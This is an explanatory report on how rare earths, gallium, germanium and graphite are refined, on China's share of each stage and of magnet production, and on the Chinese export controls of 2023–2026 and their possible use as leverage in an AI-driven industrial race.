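# China's control of mineral refining and magnet production as leverage in an industrial race

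## How rare earths, gallium, germanium and graphite are refined, and where

China refines most of the world's rare earths, gallium and battery graphite, is the largest producer of germanium, and makes about 94% of the world's sintered permanent magnets. These are small markets, but electric motors, chips, optical fibre and lithium-ion batteries depend on them. Since 2023 the Chinese government has required export licences for much of this trade, with each licence permitting shipment of a controlled good to a named user. It could go further and cut off supply to a rival, either by a formal ban or by withholding licences. How much leverage a cut-off would give China in an industrial race matters most if AI makes industry grow very fast, because a country short of magnets or refined metals might then fall behind quickly in robots, chips and energy equipment.

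Takeoff is a period in which AI makes technical and economic progress much faster than it is today. An industrial explosion is fast, compounding growth in physical production that begins once robots and factories can build more robots and factories. Neither has happened yet, so estimating China's leverage has to start with finding the chokepoints in today's industry, the stages so concentrated that whoever controls them can deny an input to everyone downstream.

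### From ore to separated oxides

The rare earths are 17 metals, made up of the 15 lanthanides plus scandium and yttrium. They are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, though deposits worth mining are uncommon. Four of them go into the strongest permanent magnets. Neodymium and praseodymium are light rare earths, and the trade calls the pair NdPr because refiners sell them together and magnet makers use them together. Dysprosium and terbium are heavy rare earths. The terms refer to atomic weight, but the split also matters for supply because the two groups come largely from different ores.

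*Rare Earth Elements*, published by the International Energy Agency in April 2026, traces rare earths from the main ores to the finished magnet. Most light rare earths come from hard rock. Bastnaesite is the chief ore at Bayan Obo in northern China, the world's largest rare earth mine, and at Mountain Pass in California. Monazite, the ore at Mount Weld in Australia, also contains radioactive thorium and some uranium. Most heavy rare earths come from ion-adsorption clays in southern China and Myanmar. These clays form when granite weathers, and the rare earth ions in them are loosely bound to the surface of the mineral grains.

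Hard-rock and clay ores need different treatment at first. Hard-rock miners crush and mill the ore, then use flotation, gravity and magnets to collect the rare earth minerals into a concentrate. They "crack" the concentrate with heat and strong acid or alkali, leach out the rare earths, and remove impurities such as iron and thorium. Clay miners can skip the crushing. They run a salt solution through the clay in a heap, a tank or the hillside itself, and the salt displaces the rare earth ions. This method is cheap, but it can poison soil and groundwater where nobody enforces safeguards. Both routes produce a powder of mixed rare earth carbonates or oxalates that is stable enough to ship long distances.

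A magnet maker cannot use the mixture, so refiners separate it into individual oxides. Separation is the central technical step in the business, and it is hard because the elements are so alike. In solution, nearly all of them form ions with a 3+ charge, and each lanthanide ion is only about 1% smaller than the one before it in the periodic table, so no simple reaction precipitates neodymium and leaves praseodymium behind. The usual industrial method is solvent extraction, also called liquid–liquid extraction (Lake, Siegrist and colleagues, 2025, *Recent Advances in Rare Earth Element Recovery*).

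The refiner dissolves the mixture in acid and stirs it together with an organic liquid, typically kerosene, that carries an extractant, often an organic acid of phosphorus whose molecules bind metal ions. The watery and the oily liquid separate again when the stirring stops. Smaller ions bind to such an extractant a little more tightly, so a slightly larger share of the neodymium than of the praseodymium ends up in the kerosene. Chemists express this with a distribution ratio, D: the concentration of a metal in the organic liquid divided by its concentration in the water. The separation factor of two metals is the ratio of their Ds:

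separation factor = D(Nd) / D(Pr)

Two elements with a separation factor of 1 would not separate at all, and for neighbouring rare earths the factor is often below 2. If it is 1.5, one ideal contact makes the ratio of neodymium to praseodymium 1.5 times as high in the kerosene as in the water. To split an even mixture into two products, each 99.9% pure, a plant has to reach a ratio of 999 to 1 at one end and 1 to 999 at the other. This takes at least ln(999 × 999) / ln(1.5), or about 34, ideal contacts. With a factor of 10, six would be enough.

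Real plants need more than the minimum number of contacts, because they have to draw off product and because the liquids never quite reach equilibrium. Each contact takes place in a mixer-settler, a stirred box followed by a still one. Operators connect these in long rows and send the two liquids through in opposite directions, so that the kerosene meets increasingly pure solutions as it moves along. Each row makes one cut, and separating n elements takes n − 1 cuts. A whole plant therefore needs hundreds of steps, and *CMI Project 1.2.14*, a research summary from the US government's Ames National Laboratory, gives the same figure.

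Long rows of tanks are also difficult to design and tune, since changing the acidity or flow in one tank alters the balance in the others. *Design of Multi-Stage Solvent Extraction Process for Separation of Rare Earth Elements* (Srivastava, Werner and Honaker, 2023) attributes the difficulty of determining the number of stages to low separation factors and complicated equilibrium chemistry. Running costs are also high. For a plant that treats 18,000 tons of rare earth solution a year, Lake and colleagues list about 34,000 tons of hydrochloric acid, 227,000 cubic metres of water, 273 tons of kerosene, 120 tons of extractant and 6.9 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. Most of the water and acid becomes waste that must be treated. Chinese plants mainly use hydrochloric acid, while those in Estonia and France use nitric acid.

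### From oxide to magnet

Rare earth oxides are good enough for catalysts, glass and ceramics, but magnets need the metal. Refiners make it by passing a current through molten salt that contains the oxide, or by heating a rare earth compound with a more reactive metal such as calcium. They then melt the rare earth metal with iron and boron to make the alloy for neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets, the standard type in compact high-torque motors. The alloy's main crystal has two neodymium atoms for every fourteen of iron and one of boron, and rare earths make up roughly 30% of the magnet's weight.

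Iron supplies most of the magnetism in a neodymium magnet, but on its own it loses its magnetisation easily. Neodymium and praseodymium atoms add some magnetism and, more usefully, hold the magnetisation in one direction in the crystal, which makes the magnet both strong and permanent. Heat lowers the magnet's coercivity, which is the opposing field needed to demagnetise it. In a working motor, the magnet gets hot while the windings apply opposing fields, so a magnet that is excellent at room temperature can fail permanently.

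Dysprosium and terbium solve this problem by holding the direction of magnetisation much more firmly. Adding a few per cent of them raises the coercivity enough for the magnet to run hot. Makers usually rate a basic grade without heavy rare earths to about 80 °C, while NdFeB magnets with all four elements can withstand up to 230 °C, according to the IEA. Manufacturers have reason to use as little dysprosium and terbium as they can, both because the metals add cost and because the magnetism of their atoms points against that of the iron, so each extra gram weakens the magnet slightly. A shortage of heavy rare earths first affects motors that run hot under heavy loads, and largely spares loudspeakers and many small household motors.

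To make a sintered magnet, the manufacturer casts the molten alloy onto a cooled wheel, where it freezes into thin flakes. Mills grind the flakes into particles a few micrometres across, each close to a single crystal, under inert gas because the powder can catch fire. A press compacts the powder inside a strong magnetic field, which aligns the crystals. A vacuum furnace at a little over 1,000 °C then sinters the block, fusing the particles into a dense solid without fully melting them. Finally, the manufacturer cuts the block, coats it against rust and magnetises it with a pulse of magnetic field. Bonded magnets are cheaper and weaker. To make them, the manufacturer mixes the powder with a plastic binder and moulds it into small or awkward shapes, mostly for appliances and electronics.

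Grain-boundary diffusion reduces the amount of heavy rare earths a magnet needs. Demagnetisation usually starts at the surface of the crystal grains, so dysprosium in the middle of a grain does little good. The manufacturer therefore coats a finished sintered magnet with a dysprosium or terbium compound, rather than mixing the metal into the whole alloy, and heats it to around 900 °C. The thin layer between the grains softens, and the heavy atoms travel along it into the magnet and form a shell around each grain that resists demagnetisation. This gives most of the protection with a fraction of the material. The method works best in thin magnets, because the atoms travel only a few millimetres, and companies have patented it heavily.

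Rare earth products are much the same from one supplier to another up to the metal stage, but magnet makers work to each customer's required shape, field strength and temperature rating. A motor manufacturer that loses its magnet supplier therefore cannot simply buy the same tonnage from another.

### Gallium and germanium

Gallium is a by-product, nearly always of aluminium production, so its supply depends on that industry. Alumina refineries dissolve bauxite, the ore of aluminium, in hot caustic soda, let aluminium hydroxide crystallise out, and reuse the liquor. Gallium in the ore also dissolves, and it builds up in the liquor with each cycle. Refineries that recover gallium pass part of the liquor through a resin that captures it, wash it off, and extract the metal by electrolysis. The product is low-purity gallium, around 99.99%. Chip makers need several more nines of purity, so specialist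 firms repeatedly recrystallise the metal before it goes into gallium arsenide and gallium nitride wafers for radio, laser and power chips.

The February 2026 *Mineral Commodity Summaries* from the US Geological Survey (USGS) put the average gallium content of bauxite at 50 parts per million, or one tonne of gallium in 20,000 tonnes of ore. World gallium output in 2025 was about 900 tonnes, the amount contained in some 18 million tonnes of bauxite, and miners dig several hundred million tonnes of bauxite a year. Even allowing for poor recovery, bauxite is plentiful enough that gallium output is now limited by the number of alumina refineries with a circuit for extracting gallium. Almost no refinery outside China has one in operation.

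Germanium comes from zinc ores and coal. Some zinc ores contain traces of it, which collect in the residues when a smelter roasts and leaches the zinc concentrate. Certain brown coals, mainly in China and Russia, contain more germanium than most coals, and when a power station or dedicated furnace burns them, the germanium evaporates and settles in the fly ash. In both cases, the refiner treats the residue or ash with hydrochloric acid to make germanium tetrachloride, a liquid that boils at about 84 °C, and distils it to separate it from nearly everything else. Optical fibre makers use the purified tetrachloride directly. For infrared lenses and satellite solar cells, refiners react it with water to make germanium dioxide, then use hydrogen to reduce the dioxide to metal.

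By-product supply responds weakly to price, because zinc companies do not open mines to produce more germanium. It also depends on smelters staying open, since a smelter that closes stops producing by-products too. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (July 2026) reports that the fees mining companies pay zinc and lead smelters to treat ore have turned negative, so the smelters now in effect pay to treat it. Copper smelters outside China ran at below 70% of capacity in 2025, against about 85% in China.

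A milder version of the problem affects rare earths. Every tonne of ore yields the elements in fixed proportions, regardless of demand. Cerium and lanthanum, which go into catalysts and glass polish, make up almost half the tonnage that refiners sell but very little of the revenue. The four magnet elements account for 96% of the total value, which the IEA estimates at only about $6.4 billion a year. A new refinery has to sell its cerium, or at least find somewhere to put it, in order to sell neodymium.

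### Graphite

Most lithium-ion batteries have a graphite anode, the electrode that stores lithium when the battery is charged. The graphite can be mined or made from by-products of oil refining.

Natural graphite starts as flakes in rock, which flotation separates into a concentrate of about 95% carbon. Mills then roll the flakes into rounded particles some 10 to 20 micrometres across, which pack more densely in the electrode. Half or more of the material becomes fines during milling and is not used in batteries. Acid, commonly hydrofluoric, or very high heat raises the purity to 99.95%. The USGS calls this product spherical purified graphite. Finally, the manufacturer coats the particles with pitch and bakes them to form a thin layer of carbon that protects the graphite from the battery's electrolyte.

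Synthetic graphite is made from petroleum coke or coal-tar pitch. Manufacturers grind the material and heat it to nearly 3,000 °C, often for days, until the disordered carbon forms graphite layers. The raw materials are common, but the process uses so much electricity that its profitability depends on cheap power. Synthetic graphite lasts through more charging cycles than natural graphite and now makes up most anode material, so China's share of graphite mining matters less than its share of battery-grade processing, which covers both natural and synthetic graphite.

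### China's share at each stage

According to the IEA, China accounted for 60% of the mining and 91% of the refining of neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium in 2024, and for 94% of the production of sintered permanent magnets. The IEA also gives 94% for the heat-resistant NdFeB magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium. The figure is best read as covering sintered magnets in general, which leaves no separate estimate for the heat-resistant ones. China's share of bonded magnet production was 80%.

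The refining figure has since fallen. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), the press release for the July Outlook, reports that the top supplier's share of rare earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025 because of new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a note on the same Outlook from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, gives 84% and specifies that this figure is for the elements used in permanent magnets. The 91% and the 84 or 85% therefore appear to measure the same thing a year apart.

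The Outlook also states, in its chapter on future supply, that China accounts for over 90% of the refining of gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths. It groups all four materials together without specifying the year or which rare earths are included. The number fits 2023 or 2024 but cannot be right for the magnet elements in 2025, for which 85% is the better figure. China's share of refining these elements fell by six points in one year, which raised the rest of the world's share from 9% to about 15%.

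| Stage | China's share | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining of magnet rare earths (Nd, Pr, Dy, Tb) | 60% | 2024 | IEA |
| Mining of all rare earths, by oxide weight | about 69% | 2025 | USGS |
| Refining of magnet rare earths | 91% | 2024 | IEA |
| Refining of magnet rare earths | 84–85% | 2025 | IEA, BOFIT |
| Sintered permanent magnets | 94% | 2024 | IEA |
| Bonded permanent magnets | 80% | 2024 | IEA |
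| Primary low-purity gallium | 99% | 2025 | USGS |
| Germanium | largest producer, no reliable share | 2025 | USGS |
| Mining of natural graphite | 80–82% | 2025 | USGS |
| Battery-grade graphite | 94% | 2025 | BOFIT |

The two mining figures for rare earths differ because the higher one counts every rare earth element, including cerium and lanthanum. It is also based on China's official production quota and leaves out undocumented mining. The USGS does not give a world total for germanium because most producers do not publish their output and the available estimates are hard to check.

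In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91%, so close to a third of world supply must have come from foreign mines and gone through Chinese plants. Much of the heavy rare earths in that foreign ore came from Myanmar, which mined over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium that year, largely in informal operations in Kachin State near the Chinese border. China therefore depends on a foreign source for the elements that matter most in motors that run hot. Fighting and local politics closed the border at the end of 2024, which hurt Chinese refiners.

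Shares by country can also mislead about who is in control. Chinese exports of spherical graphite to Indonesia have risen, which the USGS attributes to a new Chinese-owned processing plant there. It also lists Chinese plans for similar plants in Finland, Malaysia, Morocco, Oman and Sweden. Such plants count as diversification in a table of countries, but they might not keep supplying other countries if China cut off exports. The gallium figure covers only the first, low-purity stage. Firms elsewhere upgrade the metal, including one in New York that makes high-purity gallium from imported metal and factory scrap. But without low-purity metal from China, they would soon have only scrap and a few tonnes from Japan and Russia.

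### How the concentration arose

China's mineral reserves explain only a little of its dominance of production. According to the USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026), China produced up to 98% of the world's gallium in 2023, while its share of reserves ranged from 20% for zinc to 52% for the mineral of which it holds the largest share. China has about half of known rare earth reserves, and Brazil has almost a quarter but mines hardly any.

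The United States was the leading producer of rare earths for decades. Molycorp began producing them at Mountain Pass in the early 1950s, and the mine grew with demand for europium in colour televisions. In 1983, General Motors in the United States and Sumitomo Special Metals in Japan independently announced the NdFeB magnet. It was stronger than samarium-cobalt magnets and used iron instead of expensive cobalt, which gave neodymium a large market for the first time. China had plenty of neodymium at Bayan Obo, where rare earths are mined along with iron ore, and could sell it cheaply. By 1992, as Lake and colleagues recount, China had overtaken the United States in rare earth production. Mountain Pass stopped separating rare earths in 1998, after a pipeline had leaked radioactive waste water into the desert, and stopped mining in 2002, when Chinese prices left little reason to pay for new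 waste ponds. The mine later reopened, went through a bankruptcy, and now belongs to MP Materials.

China came to dominate magnet production later than it did mining. General Motors sold its magnet business, Magnequench, in 1995 to a group that included Chinese investors, and over the next decade the new owners closed its Indiana plants and moved the work to China. In 2005, Japan still made nearly half the world's sintered magnets, about the same share as China. By 2024, Japan's share had fallen to around 5%. China's near-monopoly grew while electric cars and wind turbines were turning magnets from a niche product into a mass-market one, with much of that demand inside China.

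State policy helped the industry throughout. The IEA lists energy below market rates, cheap land and research grants, and describes a system of mining quotas that began in 2006 and spread to smelting and separation in 2012. The government used the quotas to consolidate many producers into six state-owned groups after 2016 and then into two. Since early 2024 one of them, China Rare Earth Group, has held every quota for the heavy-element clays. The state also in effect subsidized producers by tolerating pollution. Acid, ammonium and radioactive residues cost money to contain, and for years many Chinese producers did not contain them, so Western companies found it cheaper to send concentrate to China than to treat it at home. Most competitors had left the market by the time the government tightened the rules and set up a national system to trace rare earths from mine to customer, partly to shut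 down illegal mines.

The industry now stays in China mostly because of experience and scale. The IEA points to accumulated operating knowledge, the clustering of suppliers and customers, and the size of Chinese plants, which together mean that newcomers elsewhere face higher costs and long waits for equipment. Gallium production followed the same pattern in a smaller market. Kazakhstan stopped primary production in 2013, Hungary in 2015, Germany in 2016 and Ukraine probably in 2022, while Chinese refineries built capacity for 1,600 tonnes a year, well above world consumption of newly produced gallium, which is about 900 tonnes.

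## China's export controls from 2023 to 2026

China's government limited rare earth exports by tonnage until 2015, when it abolished the quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. For the next eight years, foreign companies could buy gallium or magnets with little interference. Under the controls China has introduced since 2023, officials decide who may buy and for what purpose, but set no limit on quantity.

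The controls rest mainly on the Export Control Law of 2020 and on regulations for dual-use items, meaning goods, technology and services with both civilian and military uses. *中国出口管制新规要点解析* (贾, 蒋 and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes a system built around a control list that has gathered dual-use items in one place since December 2024. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) can cut off exports of an item without a new law, because it adds items to the list by announcement and nobody may then export them without a licence.

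The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Announced | Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | No. 23 of 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force since 1 August 2023 |
| 20 October 2023 | No. 39 of 2023 | Licences for some natural and synthetic graphite | In force since 1 December 2023 |
| 21 December 2023 | Revised technology catalogue | Ban on exporting technology for rare earth separation, metal-making and magnets | In force |
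| 3 December 2024 | No. 46 of 2024, clause 1 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users or for military uses | In force |
| 3 December 2024 | No. 46 of 2024, clause 2 | Refusal in principle of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| 4 April 2025 | No. 18 of 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing samarium, terbium or dysprosium | In force, never suspended |
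| 9 October 2025 | No. 55 of 2025 | Licences for superhard materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| 9 October 2025 | No. 56 of 2025 | Licences for rare earth processing equipment and supplies | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| 9 October 2025 | No. 57 of 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| 9 October 2025 | No. 58 of 2025 | Licences for some lithium batteries, battery materials and graphite anodes | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
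| 9 October 2025 | No. 61 of 2025 | Extraterritorial rule for goods made abroad | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| 9 October 2025 | No. 62 of 2025 | Licences for rare earth technology and technical help | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| 6 January 2026 | No. 1 of 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports that would help Japan's military | In force |
| February 2026 | Nos. 11 and 12 of 2026 | Listing of 40 Japanese companies and institutions | In force |
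| 22 June 2026 | No. 23 of 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports to ten US companies, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth | In force |

### Gallium, germanium, graphite and the ban on the United States

The 2023 rules for gallium and germanium cover both the metals and the compounds that industry buys, including gallium arsenide, gallium nitride, germanium dioxide and germanium tetrachloride. A foreign chip or fibre maker therefore cannot avoid the licence requirement by ordering a compound instead of the metal. The rules apply to exports to every country.

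The graphite rules have a larger gap. They cover natural flake graphite and its products, including the spherical graphite in battery anodes. They cover synthetic graphite only if it meets thresholds of purity, strength and density that suit solid blocks better than anode powder. MOFCOM first listed synthetic anode material by name in October 2025, in a notice it has since suspended. Because most of the world's anode material is synthetic, much of it now appears to leave China without a dual-use licence.

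In December 2023 MOFCOM and the science ministry revised a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may not export. It already covered technology for extracting and separating rare earths, and the ministries added technology for making rare earth metals, alloys and several kinds of magnet, including NdFeB. Companies cannot apply for a licence to export these technologies. The ban withholds know-how, such as how to design and tune hundreds of mixer-settlers, so it affects how fast other countries can build plants rather than what they can buy today.

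A year later, in December 2024, MOFCOM issued notice No. 46, which targeted the United States alone. 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026) reprints its two operative clauses. Clause 1 bans dual-use exports to American military users and for military purposes. Under clause 2, MOFCOM would "in principle" refuse licences to send the United States gallium, germanium, antimony (a metalloid used in flame retardants and ammunition) and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. Exporters of graphite to the United States would face closer checks on the buyer and the use. The notice also threatens legal action against anyone, in any country, who passes the Chinese goods on to American buyers in breach of these rules.

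### The April 2025 licences for rare earths

MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) required export licences for seven elements from the day it was published: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The list covers each element's metal, alloys, oxide and other compounds, as well as sputtering targets, the plates from which chip and display makers deposit thin films.

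Neodymium and praseodymium are not on the list. Samarium-cobalt magnets need an export licence, as do NdFeB magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium. Basic NdFeB magnets, such as those used in loudspeakers, are exempt. MOFCOM thus chose to control the magnets that can work at high temperatures and the heavy elements in which foreign refiners are weakest.

The April 2025 rules have had the widest practical effect and have applied without a break since 4 April 2025. Asiatopro's *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か* (2026), a Japanese guide to the controls, notes that people often mistakenly think these rules are on hold and the better-known October package is in force. The guide reports that JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, judged the April rules the most disruptive of 2025, based on the number of companies that asked it for help. It counts 97 controlled items by customs code, though the codes are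 for reference only and the rules may cover more.

### How an exporter gets a licence

Suppose a magnet maker in Ningbo sells two tonnes of dysprosium-bearing NdFeB magnets to a motor manufacturer in Germany. The seller finds the magnets on the control list, under number 1C905, and then applies to MOFCOM to export them.

The file contains the sales contract, a technical description or test report, identity papers for the seller's legal representative and responsible staff, and documents on the end user and end use. In these last documents, the German company must state how it will use the magnets and promise not to change that use, or pass the magnets to anyone else, without Chinese permission. During 2025 Western companies complained that officials wanted much more, including product photographs, production details and customer lists. A thorough reviewer can learn from such files which foreign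 factory depends on which magnet, and how heavily.

MOFCOM then weighs national security, China's international obligations, the sensitivity of the goods, the destination, the end user and the exporter's record. The regulations allow it 45 working days, or about nine weeks, from when it accepts the application, not counting time spent on expert assessment or end-user checks. It refers exports with a major bearing on national security to the State Council, China's cabinet. A factory can therefore run out of parts before an export is approved, as several car makers found in the spring of 2025.

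An exporter with a licence enters the control number on the customs declaration. MOFCOM also requires exporters, including sellers of uncontrolled magnets, to state in the remarks whether their goods are on the control list. If customs officers doubt the answer, they hold the shipment until they resolve the question. Officers cannot see whether a finished magnet contains dysprosium, so even a basic magnet may be held for a laboratory test.

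An ordinary licence covers one export to one end user and lasts at most a year. A general licence covers repeated exports of specified goods, to one or several end users, for up to three years. To qualify, the exporter must run an internal compliance system that satisfies MOFCOM. If the Ningbo company ships monthly to ten customers, it might need 120 ordinary licences a year, each with its own review, instead of a single general licence. In December 2025 MOFCOM confirmed that it had granted general licences to some exporters. These licences remove most of the delay for the customers they cover, but MOFCOM still decides which exporters and customers are covered.

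### The October 2025 package

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM published six notices, four of them jointly with the customs administration. No. 57 added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the list. No. 55 covered superhard materials. No. 58 covered synthetic graphite anodes, some cathode materials and lithium-ion cells that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, more than most electric-car cells do.

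No. 56 controlled exports of equipment for the refineries that other countries were trying to build. The equipment listed in MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第56号* (2025) includes centrifugal extractors, roasting kilns, crystallisation tanks and, for separation, mixer-settlers with a mixing chamber of 0.5 to 14.2 cubic metres. It also covers parts such as stirrers, paddles and the electric motors that drive them. Very little of this equipment is highly specialised, but Chinese firms make it cheaply and in large quantities.

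No. 62 controlled the export of know-how. MOFCOM's *レアアース関連技術に対する輸出管理実施の決定* (2025), a Japanese translation of the notice, lists technology for mining, separation, metal-making, magnet production and recycling, as well as help with assembling, commissioning, maintaining, repairing or upgrading a production line. Exporters must also ask for permission to supply any unlisted good or service that they know will go into rare earth production abroad. Under these terms, a Chinese engineer who flew out to fix a furnace in a foreign magnet plant could need a licence.

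### The extraterritorial rule

No. 61 was the largest departure from earlier practice, because it applied to sales between two foreign companies. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would require a Chinese licence in three situations:

- A Japanese company buys Chinese dysprosium, makes a magnet with it and sells the magnet to Germany. The rule applies if the controlled Chinese rare earths account for 0.1% or more of the magnet's value.
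- A factory in Vietnam makes a listed magnet with Chinese production technology. The rule applies even if all the material comes from elsewhere. (The translation implies that the material must be Chinese as well, but the original, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025第61号* (2025), has no such condition.)
- A German trader buys a listed magnet from China and resells it to Mexico.

The 0.1% threshold is so low that ten cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium or terbium would bring a $100 motor under the rule, since the list includes parts, components and modules that contain the magnets. American export rules use the same kind of calculation, but their threshold for most destinations is 25%. China's list of materials is short, however. Neodymium does not count towards the 0.1%, and the rule leaves out neodymium magnets that contain neither terbium nor dysprosium.

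MOFCOM said that it would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users, for companies on its control and watch lists, and for any subsidiary at least half owned by one of those companies. It would decide case by case on goods for research on AI with potential military uses, and on goods for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials to produce those chips. The rule would have applied to the magnets in the motors that position a wafer and the sputtering targets used to coat it, but not to the chips themselves.

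Chinese customs officers cannot inspect a shipment from Osaka to Hamburg, so the ministry's rule would require every seller to give the next buyer a signed declaration stating the percentage of controlled Chinese content and the duty to obtain a licence before exporting again. A company that ignored the rule would risk losing its own Chinese supply. It is unclear how far down the supply chain the duty applies, because the list stops at parts and modules while the model declaration extends to any finished item above the threshold.

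### Suspended, then extended

Most of the package never took effect, because MOFCOM suspended all six notices on 7 November 2025, after the American and Chinese presidents met in South Korea. The four joint notices were due to start on 8 November, and the parts of No. 61 on Chinese content and Chinese technology on 1 December. Only No. 62 and the resale part of No. 61 had applied from the day of publication, and they were in force for about four weeks.

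The suspension order, MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), identifies the notices by number and suspends them until 10 November 2026. It applies to all destinations, although it came out of talks with Washington. It does not suspend the April licences or the 2023 technology ban. Two days after the order, the ministry suspended clause 2 of the ban on exports to the United States until 27 November 2026.

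With clause 2 on hold, an American buyer of gallium is again in the same position as every other foreign buyer, whose supplier has needed a licence since August 2023. The White House described the agreement as the de facto removal of the controls China had imposed since 2023, saying that China would issue general licences for American users, but the Chinese notices do not support that description.

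MOFCOM renewed both suspensions in November 2026, shortly before they were due to expire. On 9 November it extended the pause on the October package to 10 January 2027, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it announced that clause 2, the ban on exports to the United States, would stay suspended from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Clause 1, on military users, "remained in place", according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

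The first suspensions lasted a year and the new ones two months. Analysts link this to the timetable of the trade truce, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). If MOFCOM does nothing more, the extraterritorial rule will take effect on 11 January 2027, the date listed in Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures. Foreign manufacturers have to plan for the rule even though it does not bind them.

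### Controls on Japan and on two American rare earth companies

While the October package was on hold, MOFCOM turned to measures against particular countries and companies. On 6 January 2026 it banned the export of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, for military purposes, and to any other user or use that would help raise Japan's military strength. The notice has no list of its own, so whether a sale is legal depends on the buyer and the purpose. A Japanese magnet maker with one defence customer cannot easily tell whether the ban also covers its civilian orders. In February the ministry listed 40 Japanese companies and institutions. It put half of them, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on a watch list for buyers whose end uses it says it cannot verify.

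On 22 June 2026 MOFCOM added ten American companies to its control list. Eight work mainly in defence. The other two are MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, and USA Rare Earth, which is developing magnet production in Oklahoma. The order bans exports of dual-use items to all ten companies, forbids anyone in any country to transfer such items of Chinese origin to them, and stops deliveries already under way unless the ministry gives special permission. Shanghai Metals Market, a Chinese price-reporting firm, argues in *China Hits Back* that the order has a negligible effect on China's magnet exports but cuts MP Materials and USA Rare Earth off from Chinese processing chemicals and technical help.

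That probably overstates the order's current effect. The order covers dual-use items, but No. 56, the notice that put controls on separation equipment and supplies, is on hold. The 2023 ban already withheld the core technology from everyone. If No. 56 came back into force in January, however, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth would need special permission to buy Chinese mixer-settlers, while other American refiners could apply for licences.

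### Security policy or bargaining tool

MOFCOM says the purpose of the 2025 licences is "to safeguard national security and interests and fulfill international obligations such as non-proliferation". The military case is real, because samarium-cobalt and dysprosium-bearing magnets go into missiles and combat aircraft, and yttrium goes into the coatings that protect jet engine blades. Chinese officials add that a licence is not a ban, that they approve compliant civilian applications, and that other governments also control dual-use goods. In China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026), the economist Ding Rijia calls the system increasingly rules-based and says it helps China balance the use of its resources against security.

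Critics in the United States, Europe and Japan see the controls as economic coercion presented as security policy, and cite their timing. MOFCOM announced the ban on exports to the United States one day after Washington tightened its export controls on chips. The April licensing requirements came two days after new American tariffs, and the October package came ten days after Washington extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed firms.

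Chinese sources support much of this reading. 贾 and colleagues see the October notices as both a response to recent American restrictions and an improvement to China's own system. The ministry called the June 2026 listing a reciprocal countermeasure. Two weeks earlier, the Pentagon had added BYD, Alibaba and dozens of other firms to its list of Chinese military companies. According to a bulletin from the Shenzhen Commerce Bureau, the ministry justified the January controls on Japan by citing the Japanese leader's remarks about Taiwan.

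The suspensions also suggest that the controls serve both security and bargaining, and that bargaining determines when the broader ones apply. MOFCOM kept the ban on American military users throughout, which fits a security policy, but it suspended the rest of the American ban and the whole October package for periods that matched a trade truce. If worldwide licences for separation equipment were essential to non-proliferation, the ministry would be unlikely to renew their suspension two months at a time.

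In October 2026 a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce offered to keep easing the approval of rare earth licences for Europe, and in the same statement hoped that Europe would help settle "key individual cases" over licences for Chinese entities (Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026)). Trade can also change substantially without any change in the rules. Customs data in China Daily show that in June 2026 China's exports of rare earths and related products to the United States were 49% lower than a year earlier, and those to Japan 44% lower, while shipments to the Netherlands more than doubled. The figures include goods that need no licence, and weaker demand may explain part of the fall.

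## The view that control of refining can hold a rival back

China's Ministry of Commerce can slow a country's supply of magnets and metals without changing any rules. Some analysts think China could use this power to hold back a rival's industry for years, not just disrupt its factories for a few months. They argue that nearly every compact motor needs these materials, few companies outside China can process them, and Beijing can make it hard for others to learn how.

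### Who holds the view

Americans who hold this view mostly fear what it implies, and they usually call China's position a "chokehold". Rhodium Group's 2026 report *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* uses the word and argues that Beijing has enough leverage over raw materials, magnets and batteries to "throttle" physical AI (robots, drones and self-driving vehicles) in the United States. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Tobin (2025) warned that American robotics was on course to depend heavily on Chinese components. She calls China's methods "brute force economics", meaning that the state uses all its power to win its companies a dominant world share in strategic sectors. She says the Communist Party's newest aim is to dominate "the tools of production", the machines and materials that determine who can manufacture at all.

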